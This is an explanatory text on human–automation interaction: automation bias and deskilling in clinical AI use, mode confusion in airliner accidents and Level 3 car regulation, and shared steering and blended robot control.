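Suppose right advice raises a person's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. The advice then helps overall only if it is wrong in fewer than 20% of cases. At an error rate of 5% it raises accuracy by 7.5 points, and at the 30% in Dratsch's experiment it lowers accuracy by 5. However, the loss from wrong advice may be larger when errors are rare, because people who rarely see an error may become worse at catching one.

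In a study of knee scans, AI support raised the accuracy of forty clinicians looking for torn ligaments from 87.2% to 96.4%, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than two per 100 readings, came from automation bias.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish breast screening trial in which AI marked suspicious areas for radiologists and determined whether one or two of them read each scan. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers. In the final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026), screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

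The 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed between screenings is less certain. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, although they rule out the 20% increase the researchers set as the limit of acceptable harm. The trial also tested the whole arrangement at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of sending riskier scans to a second reader.

Older software made image readers less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. It also cites a large study in which computer-aided detection lowered accuracy from 0.919 to 0.871, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Designers therefore can't assume a product will help just because another product for the same task did.

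### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people reject advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists it as a risk alongside automation bias.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors had access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained little of the possible improvement.

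The scores do not show why. Doctors may have rejected correct suggestions or not known how to ask for useful ones. Training might help with the second problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent studies have found stronger benefits when doctors were trained to use AI or when the AI was built into the way they worked.

Designers should measure both how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only wrong advice.

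### Loss of skill

Following good advice may eventually make people worse at doing the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility in doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

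The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The mix of patients also changed, although the fall in detection rates remained after the researchers accounted for age and sex. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly reflect an unusually good period before the centres began using AI.

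In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. If the software helped and the only change was a loss of unaided skill, the assisted rate should have been at least as high as before. A faster pace, a different mix of patients or chance might explain the shortfall. Budzyń and colleagues also infer that trials comparing AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate its benefit because using AI has made the unaided doctors worse.

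The doctors may also have been less careful on AI-free days without having lost any skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happened after AI was completely withdrawn. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows the share of patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

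| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may fade once people stop using AI. Their trial could have missed a small loss, because some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase and ordinary learning could have hidden a decline. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI even while it was on, and the researchers mention algorithm aversion as a possible reason. Some doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing.

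Overall detection rates may also hide a change in what doctors find. A Japanese study found no loss of unaided skill over three years, but a letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

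Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. According to Flying magazine, they had more trouble working out what had gone wrong and keeping track of their position without a moving map. Casner told Inside Science that pilots noticed faults in instruments such as the altimeter but were not good at investigating them.

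Some research finds manual skills intact, but Budzyń and colleagues cite a study in which heavy use of automation had weakened them. Still, Casner's result suggests that a flying test confined to steering could miss the skills most at risk, which are also the ones a pilot needs to judge whether a machine's advice makes sense.

### Which remedies work

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise theirs. In 67 of 560 assessments, their revision crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side. Of these revisions, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not make these new errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

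Deciding first therefore does not prevent automation bias, and these figures don't show how much it reduces the bias. It requires a complete unaided assessment of every case, which removes most of the time the machine could have saved. Its clearest advantage is a record of which decisions the machine changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who had read each mammogram first sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's opinion. Their main reason was trust in the AI, so they could become more confident without finding anything new in the image.

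Showing uncertainty has better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

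Doctors can read a coloured light in a moment, so this remedy takes little of their time. But the trial tested the two signals together, so its results don't show which one helped. The rating would also fail if the other models made the same mistake as the first, and a green light would then make wrong advice more convincing.

The 50% error rate also makes the result harder to apply. Suppose a warning improves decisions by 20 points when the advice is wrong but worsens them by 5 when it is right, because people reject some good advice. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, the average gain is 7.5 points. In a clinic where 5% is wrong, the average change is 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 5, a loss of 3.75 points. Trials of remedies should report results for right and wrong advice separately, so designers can calculate the benefit at their own system's error rate.

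A system can withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from giving clinicians wrong advice but made them miss more conditions. Clinicians may have made these errors of omission because they took the absence of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. A message such as "not assessed" might prevent this misunderstanding, but designers would need to test it.

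The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. An explanation is therefore more likely to help if it makes the advice quicker to check, for example by pointing to the part of a scan that led to a diagnosis, than if it only makes the advice sound plausible. In a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, people were better at judging AI advice when they saw ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score. Reading these details takes time in every case, including the many in which the advice is right.

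Telling people that they are accountable takes almost no time, but it did not help in the hiring study, and Mosier and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on pilots. Pilots who already felt responsible for their performance did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Adding a second person takes far more staff time, and the crews in Skitka's experiment did no better than individuals. The EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match may work better than a shared check, because neither can assume that the other has looked, but both could still defer to the same machine.

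In the experiment with crews, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias. The doctors in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of learning about AI, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training helped.

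Those courses mainly told people about errors. A hospital could also mix real failures of its own system into practice cases, then show each doctor which failures they had accepted. Twenty cases at three minutes each would take an hour. The cases should include tumours that the software did not mark, since omissions are the errors that instruction alone failed to reduce.

Regular practice without the machine is meant to preserve skill. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They argue that doctors may be shifting effort to other parts of the examination, which is harmless as long as they can still cope when the AI fails or misleads them. Casner's team likewise recommended extra practice for pilots, in flight or in simulators. The colonoscopy studies did not test whether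 such practice works, and Budzyń and colleagues replied that their results were meant to generate hypotheses.

Having doctors practice without AI on real patients can also deprive those patients of its benefits. Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found growths in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. If they worked without it in one examination out of ten, they would miss growths in slightly under one more patient per 100 overall. Simulators avoid this risk to patients but take staff away from other work. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, because a combined figure could stay high while doctors' unaided performance declined.

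## Making the current mode clear

An operator who is alert and willing to question the machine can still misjudge what it will do next. A driver who lifts a foot off the accelerator expects the car to slow down, but if cruise control is on, the car keeps its speed. "Cruise control on" and "cruise control off" are modes, which are system states that determine how the system responds to a given input or situation. A driver who loses track of the mode may experience an automation surprise, in which the system does something unexpected or fails to do something expected.

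Much of the research on modes comes from cockpits, because airliners have many more modes than a car with cruise control. One autopilot of the early 1990s gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

### What pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown automated cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers gave them tasks and asked them questions during the flight.

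Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but most did badly on questions about modes. Before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step, and one of the other four did not know why it was necessary. When the researchers asked how to leave the automatic approach mode, as a crew might have to do to avoid another aircraft, seven pilots could not name any method, and another seven named at least one that would not work.

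Some pilots who forgot the throttle could explain its modes correctly after the flight, so a written exam would not have revealed their failure to apply that knowledge when they needed it. However, the pilots only described the abandoned takeoff, and in a real one the moving levers might have alerted them.

Sarter and Woods quote Earl Wiener, another cockpit automation researcher, on the three questions pilots most often ask about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth, which is how it got into that mode. Pilots can answer only the first question from a label showing the current mode. To answer the others, they would also need the display to show the system's target, the event that triggered the current mode and the condition that will trigger the next one.

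### How operators lose track

Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a definition of mode confusion in which a crew believe they are in one mode when they are in another, and therefore give the wrong commands or responses. This can happen for several reasons:

- **The mode changes without a command.** An autopilot may switch modes when it reaches a preset altitude or loses a sensor. The operator has done nothing, and so has no particular reason to look at the display.
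- **The operator gives a command in the wrong mode.** The same knob may set an angle in one mode and a speed in another.
- **The operator has a wrong model of the system.** They may read the name of the mode correctly but expect that mode to do something else.

A sound or a flashing label can draw attention to a mode change the operator did not command, and controls that look and feel different make it harder to give a command in the wrong mode. Neither helps an operator who misunderstands what the mode does; that person needs better training or a simpler system.

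One accident can involve several of these causes. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. In Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Because the autopilot was already levelling off, this also activated a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the altitude limits programmed for the approach do not apply. The pilot probably did not know that selecting a new altitude would change the mode. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

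### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot could hold either a descent angle or a vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same window. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the window would have shown "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The planned angle required a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended about four times as fast.

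The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 58 | The descent begins from 5,000 feet, almost certainly in vertical speed mode |
| 37 | The descent rate settles at about 3,300 feet per minute, and its display has turned amber |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the planned path |
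| 28 | The captain notices the high airspeed and begins to extend the airbrakes |
| 16 | The captain remarks that they will have to watch the descent |
| 15 | The co-pilot reports that they are nearing the centreline of the approach |
| 1 | An automatic voice announces "two hundred" feet |

The commission could not establish for certain why the autopilot received this command. It considered two explanations quite probable. The captain may have entered "33" believing he had selected angle mode, or he may have known that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode but entered the digits from his briefing out of habit. Only the first is strictly a mode error. The commission thought a fault in the control panel much less likely, though it could not rule one out.

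The crew also had about half a minute to notice that they were too low. They were concentrating on lining up with the runway and did not make the required height checks at two points on the approach. The navigation screen showed their horizontal position on a detailed map but had no equivalent for their height. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not require. A clearer mode display might have prevented the wrong command, but the height checks, a similar display for height or a ground proximity warning might have alerted the crew to it.

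Other pilots have missed this kind of error. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007) describes a simulator test in which an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode during an approach. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high descent rate before the aircraft was well below its path. The sample was small, but the result makes it hard to blame the accident on an unusually careless crew.

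Airbus later changed the display to show "-3300" for the vertical speed. In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface*, the commission also wanted the target value shown on each pilot's main flight display, beside the instruments that show what the aircraft is doing. It criticised new airliners in general for showing modes as small groups of letters and numbers, which pilots must look at directly and decode.

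### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. Because the airspeed readings disagreed, the flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for interpreting the pilots' commands.

In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The form of alternate law that followed this failure lacked this protection. The stick looked and felt the same, but pulling it back could now stall the aircraft.

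| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| About 20 seconds | The other co-pilot reads out the message about alternate law |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 65 seconds | The aircraft peaks at nearly 38,000 feet, already stalled |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns from his rest break |
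| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, concluded in 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall. The possible reasons it listed included the difficulty of understanding what alternate law implied, a belief that the aircraft was flying too fast, and an automatic guidance display that at times showed commands to raise the nose. The recordings cannot show whether the co-pilot was relying on the lost protection, so it is uncertain how much the change of mode contributed. His colleague had read the mode message aloud, but a pilot cannot learn from the name "alternate law" that the aircraft can now stall.

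The stall warning had its own mode. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings they needed to detect a stall, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. At one point the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. The readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so lowering the nose seemed to have triggered it.

### Asiana 214, 2013

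On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The aircraft was too high on the approach. To descend faster, the pilot at the controls selected a mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft towards a preselected altitude. The crew had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,600 feet, so it started to climb.

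The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. In flight level change mode, this put the automatic throttle into "hold", in which it stops controlling speed. Boeing created hold so that pilots could adjust the thrust by hand without disconnecting the automatic throttle, according to an article by NTSB investigator Roger Cox, published by EUROCONTROL. The display showed "HOLD", but none of the pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

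| Seconds before impact | Height | Airspeed and events |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 1,600 feet | The pilot disconnects the autopilot, and the automatic throttle then enters hold |
| About 55 | 1,000 feet | About 150 knots and falling |
| About 35 | 500 feet | Close to the target of 137 knots, with the engines still at idle |
| About 16 | 200 feet | About 120 knots |
| About 8 | 125 feet | About 112 knots; the crew push the throttles forward |
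| About 3 | Just above the water | About 103 knots, the lowest speed |

The speed fell towards the target as it should until it reached 137 knots. The aircraft behaved as if the automatic throttle were working, so the crew had little to alert them until about 35 seconds before impact.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the automatic systems, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, among the contributing factors. The investigators found that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and automatic throttle worked together. The accident was therefore mainly a case of a wrong mental model, although it also involved a mode change that nobody had explicitly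 selected.

Asiana told the NTSB that the automation's logic was inconsistent and had misled the crew, while Boeing said that all the aircraft's systems worked as expected. Both statements can be true, since a system can follow its specification and still surprise people. US and European regulators had already questioned the same throttle logic when they certified the Boeing 787. The Asiana crew did not realise that the automatic throttle would leave the levers at idle. Pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment had made a similar mistake twenty years earlier, when they forgot that an automatic throttle would push the levers forward.

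### Searching for mode traps before use

Designers can look for some of these traps on paper. In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for checking whether a machine's displays and manual give its operator enough information to predict its behaviour. In the same year, John Rushby showed how to automate this kind of search with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a system allows. The basic procedure has four steps:

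1. List the machine's states and the possible inputs, including events such as a timer running out. For each state and input, write down the next state.
2. Make the same table for the operator's simpler model, using the manual, training materials or interviews.
3. Decide which machine states correspond to each state in the operator's model.
4. Start the two models together and apply every input to both. Continue from each matching pair until no new pairs appear, and record every input after which the models disagree.

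Rushby applied his method to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. If pilots adjusted the climb rate while the aircraft was levelling off, they could cancel the level-off without realising it, and the aircraft would climb through its assigned altitude. The program found this by comparing the autopilot with a simple model of what a pilot would expect.

### A worked example with a car

The next table applies the procedure to a simplified Level 3 car, based on UN Regulation 157. The car drives itself in three of the five states: "active", "request" (asking the driver to take over) and "stopping" (carrying out a minimum-risk manoeuvre). Under the regulation, the driver cannot turn the system on again after such a manoeuvre until they have restarted the engine. The table calls this state "locked off". Each cell gives the next state.

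| Current state | Driver presses the on/off button while holding the wheel | Driver brakes without holding the wheel | Driver holds the wheel and watches the road | Other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Active | Off | Off | Engine restarts: off |
| Active | Off | Request | Active | Car reaches its limits: request |
| Request | Off | Request | Off | 10 seconds pass: stopping |
| Stopping | Locked off | Stopping | Locked off | Car halts: locked off |
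| Locked off | Locked off | Locked off | Locked off | Engine restarts: off |

Suppose the driver's mental model has only two states, "I am driving" and "the car is driving". The first corresponds to the system's "off" and "locked off" states, and the second to its other three. The driver expects the button always to switch between the two, and braking or holding the wheel always to mean "I am driving". The driver also expects to be in control once the car has stopped.

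The two models disagree in five of the 20 cells. In three of these, the driver brakes without holding the wheel and believes they are in control, but the car is still steering. In the fourth, the driver makes the same mistake after taking hold of the wheel, without turning it, while the system is active. That action would end a takeover request, but here the car keeps steering. These disagreements are confusing but often harmless, because the driver is paying attention and will probably start to steer.

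The remaining disagreement is more dangerous, and it takes five steps to reach:

1. The driver turns the system on.
2. The car reaches its limits and requests a takeover.
3. Ten seconds pass, and the car starts to stop.
4. The driver takes the wheel and drives on.
5. Some time later, the driver presses the button again and looks down at a book.

The driver believes the car is driving itself, but the system is locked off, so nobody is driving. If the driver had taken the wheel after nine seconds instead of eleven, the button would have turned the system back on. The car handles the same in both cases, so the driver has no reason to remember the difference.

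Regulation 157 partly addresses this problem by requiring the car to show the driver when automated driving won't activate. But it requires only a visual signal, which a driver already reaching for a book could miss. A designer could add a distinctive sound, then test whether real drivers notice and understand it.

Such a search finds only disagreements with the models the designer thought to write down, and it doesn't show how often a sequence will occur. The tables grow quickly. A system with 20 independent on/off settings has more than a million combinations, so engineers use software to search them. Engineers using this method also tend to assume that operators read their displays correctly. At Strasbourg, the displays for the two modes differed by a decimal point and a label, so a formal check could have passed them as distinguishable. Designers need experiments with people to find out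 whether a difference is too easy to miss.

### Turning a car's automation off

Regulation 157 is meant to prevent drivers from turning the system off by accident or believing it is on when it is off. The on/off control must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press or a press held for a set time. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system turns off, for instance by checking that they are holding the wheel.

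A driver can also take over by using the ordinary controls:

| Driver's action | Result |
|---|---|
| Steers with enough force for long enough while holding the wheel | The system turns off |
| Brakes harder than the system, or accelerates to override it, while holding the wheel | The system turns off |
| Presses either pedal beyond a set threshold without holding the wheel | The car issues a takeover request and keeps steering |
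| Takes hold of the wheel during a takeover request while paying attention | The system turns off |

The steering threshold must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive, which the car estimates from the direction of their head or eyes. This helps distinguish a driver avoiding an obstacle from one who bumped the wheel while reaching for a bag. The car may also weaken or ignore an input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. That could prevent a dangerous mistake, but it could also block a sensible action if the car's assessment of the situation is wrong.

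When the system turns off, the car must not automatically switch to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. Without this rule, a driver who turned off a Level 3 system might end up in Level 2 without noticing. The car would feel much the same because it would still be steering, but nobody would be watching the road unless the driver had understood the change. Emergency braking and similar safety functions stay on, and the car may gradually reduce its steering support to help the driver readjust.

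While the system is active, the car must continuously display a dedicated symbol and a signal in the driver's peripheral vision. When the system turns off, both must disappear and the car must make a sound, unless the preceding takeover request already included one. The sound matters because people easily overlook a light that has gone out.

UNECE Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 cars, also forbids an automatic switch to another continuous system when the driver turns assistance off. It allows a system that is "on" to be either active or on stand-by, but a system on stand-by does not steer or control speed. A driver who sees only that the system is on could therefore believe the car is steering when it is not. The regulation requires carmakers to prevent mode confusion, avoid rapid switching between active and stand-by, and tell the driver at once when the system goes on stand-by because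 it has detected that it is outside its limits.

### The 2026 Texas crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight on at the end of the street, where traffic had to turn right, and hit the house at more than 113 km/h. The street's speed limit was 48 km/h.

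The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out. Both statements may be consistent with the car's data, because a driver can override a system that is still on, and an unconscious person's foot can press a pedal. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy, but the charge does not establish what happened.

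The Next Web's summary says the NTSB found that the driver caused the crash, but the preliminary findings did not determine a probable cause. The NTSB said the driver overrode the system. This does not mean the system had turned off, because a driver may override the speed control while the car continues to steer. The findings do not specify whether the system was still steering or what warnings it gave.

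They also do not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. If he expected the car to brake for the junction anyway, the crash involved mode confusion. If he mistook the accelerator for the brake or lost consciousness, a clearer mode display would probably not have prevented the crash.

Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to record each takeover request and deactivation, with its cause and the time to within a second. If the driver pressed the accelerator, the record must show whether this turned the system off, because the driver was also holding the wheel, or only triggered a takeover request. Investigators could use the record to establish which mode the car was in, but they would need other evidence of which mode the driver thought it was in.

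## Sharing control at the same moment

Mode confusion is a risk whenever control passes back and forth between person and machine. Shared control avoids many of these switches because both act on the same controls at the same time. Their inputs may still conflict, so designers have to decide how much each contributes.

### Steering with a force the driver can feel

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe cars in which the driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel. The car calculates the steering angle it prefers, and the motor pulls the wheel towards that angle like a spring:

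motor's torque = stiffness × (car's preferred angle − actual angle)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (Nm). Suppose the stiffness is 0.1 Nm per degree, and the car's target is 10 degrees left while the driver holds the wheel straight. The driver feels this difference as a 1 Nm pull to the left and can let the wheel turn, hold it still or steer the other way. The wheel's position still determines where the car goes, so the driver can overrule the system.

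Abbink and colleagues call the stiffness the "level of haptic authority". At zero, the driver steers alone, and if the motor is too strong to resist, the car steers itself. Designers can choose any value in between, and most seem to have done so by trial and error.

The stiffness can also vary during a drive. One of Abbink and colleagues' systems stiffened the wheel as the car neared the edge of its lane, so the driver could feel how serious the error was. Most designers, however, keep the stiffness constant. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues found no published guidelines for tuning it (*Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, 2018).

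### Benefits and after-effects

Guiding forces usually make steering more accurate. In a simulator test with 42 drivers, haptic shared control reduced the largest error in curves by 11%, and drivers reversed the wheel 16% less often. But the automatic controller steering alone reduced the error by 35%. While the automation works, sharing control can be less accurate than letting it steer alone. The case for sharing depends on whether it keeps drivers better prepared for a failure.

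George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator. The drivers overtook traffic on a two-way road at 50 km/h, and in every automated run the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In some runs the driver and car shared the steering. In the others the car steered alone until the driver turned the wheel with a small force. It then gave up control until the driver had relaxed for a second.

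Drivers who shared the steering reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. The researchers detected reactions differently in the two systems, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time. The time to collision is better evidence, but it differed by only about a third of a standard deviation. The comparison system also lacked the warnings a real one would have. George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

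Drivers can also come to depend on the guiding force. In another simulator experiment, 32 people drove for about seven minutes with each of several kinds of guidance. Researchers switched the guidance off just before a curve. The table gives the average of each driver's largest distance from the lane centre.

| Guidance | Similar curve, guidance on | Curve after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
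| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when the car was about to stray more than 0.5 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The strongest guidance made drivers the most accurate while it was on, but the least accurate just after it stopped. Drivers who had been resisting the force tended to swing towards the inside of the curve when it stopped. They recovered quickly, though the road was empty. Guidance that acted only near the edge prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance and left no measurable after-effect, but drivers found it less satisfying than normal continuous guidance.

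These tests lasted minutes, so they could not show the effects of using such a car for years. Abbink and colleagues expected that feeling the automation's actions would help drivers keep their skills and notice faults, but acknowledged that nobody had shown this over long periods.

### When driver and car disagree

In most of the experiments that Abbink and colleagues reviewed, drivers occasionally steered against the force that the guidance system applied to the wheel. Lane-keeping guidance pulls towards the middle of the lane even when the driver has good reason to leave it. In one experiment cited in the review, researchers put objects in the middle of the path, and drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it.

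Abbink and colleagues' laboratory built a system that changed its target lane when the driver pushed firmly enough. It chose this over switching the car's guidance off when the driver indicates, because drivers sometimes forget to indicate. To the driver, changing lanes felt like pushing the car over a low hill, and using the indicator reduced the force needed.

When an obstacle was straight ahead, the motor in the laboratory's system stopped holding the wheel on course and, in the most urgent cases, pushed it away from the centre, so that the driver had to make an effort to keep heading for the obstacle. The driver chose which side to pass, and the car helped to complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers using this system crashed less often than those steering unaided and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a related experiment in which drivers had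 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2% without.

### Blending two commands

Someone who operates a robot arm with an ordinary joystick feels no force from the machine. The software can combine their command with its own:

u = (1 − a) × person's input + a × machine's input

Here *u* is the command the robot carries out, and *a* is the machine's share, from 0 to 1. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) showed that many earlier methods fit this formula. They proposed increasing *a* as the robot becomes more confident that it has identified the person's goal.

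One simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 50 cm and the robot's hand is 20 cm from a cup, confidence is 0.6. At that confidence, a cautious designer might set *a* to 0.3 and a bolder one might set it to 0.9. If the person's aim is 20 degrees off, the hand moves about 14 degrees off with the cautious setting and 2 degrees off with the bold one.

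Dragan and Srinivasa also used the hand's path so far, because the person does not always want the nearest object. Suppose the hand started 30 cm from a cup and 54 cm from a bottle. It has travelled 30 cm and is now 20 cm from the cup and 25 cm from the bottle. Its path would be a 20 cm detour to the cup but only a 1 cm detour to the bottle, so the bottle is the better guess.

In a test by Dragan and Srinivasa, eight people guided a robot arm to one of two objects. Strong assistance worked best on hard tasks, while participants were divided about it on easy ones. Their later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concluded that how much the robot assists should also depend on its confidence in the user.

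A person using a blended joystick can't easily tell why the arm moves differently from their command. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) points out that users usually cannot see which goal the robot has inferred. It describes two displays that address this, one that puts a box around the most likely object and one that marks every candidate with its probability.

### Why an average can hit the obstacle

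Suppose a robot is heading for a post. The person steers 20 degrees left to avoid it, while the machine steers 20 degrees right. If a is 0.5, the two commands have equal weight and cancel out, so the robot drives straight into the post, even though either command alone would have avoided it.

Unequal shares don't necessarily help. If the robot must turn at least 15 degrees to clear the post, it hits the post at any value of a between 0.125 and 0.875. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, except in contrived cases, blending cannot trap a robot permanently, because the person can always find an input that gets it moving again. But the robot may hit the post before the person finds that input.

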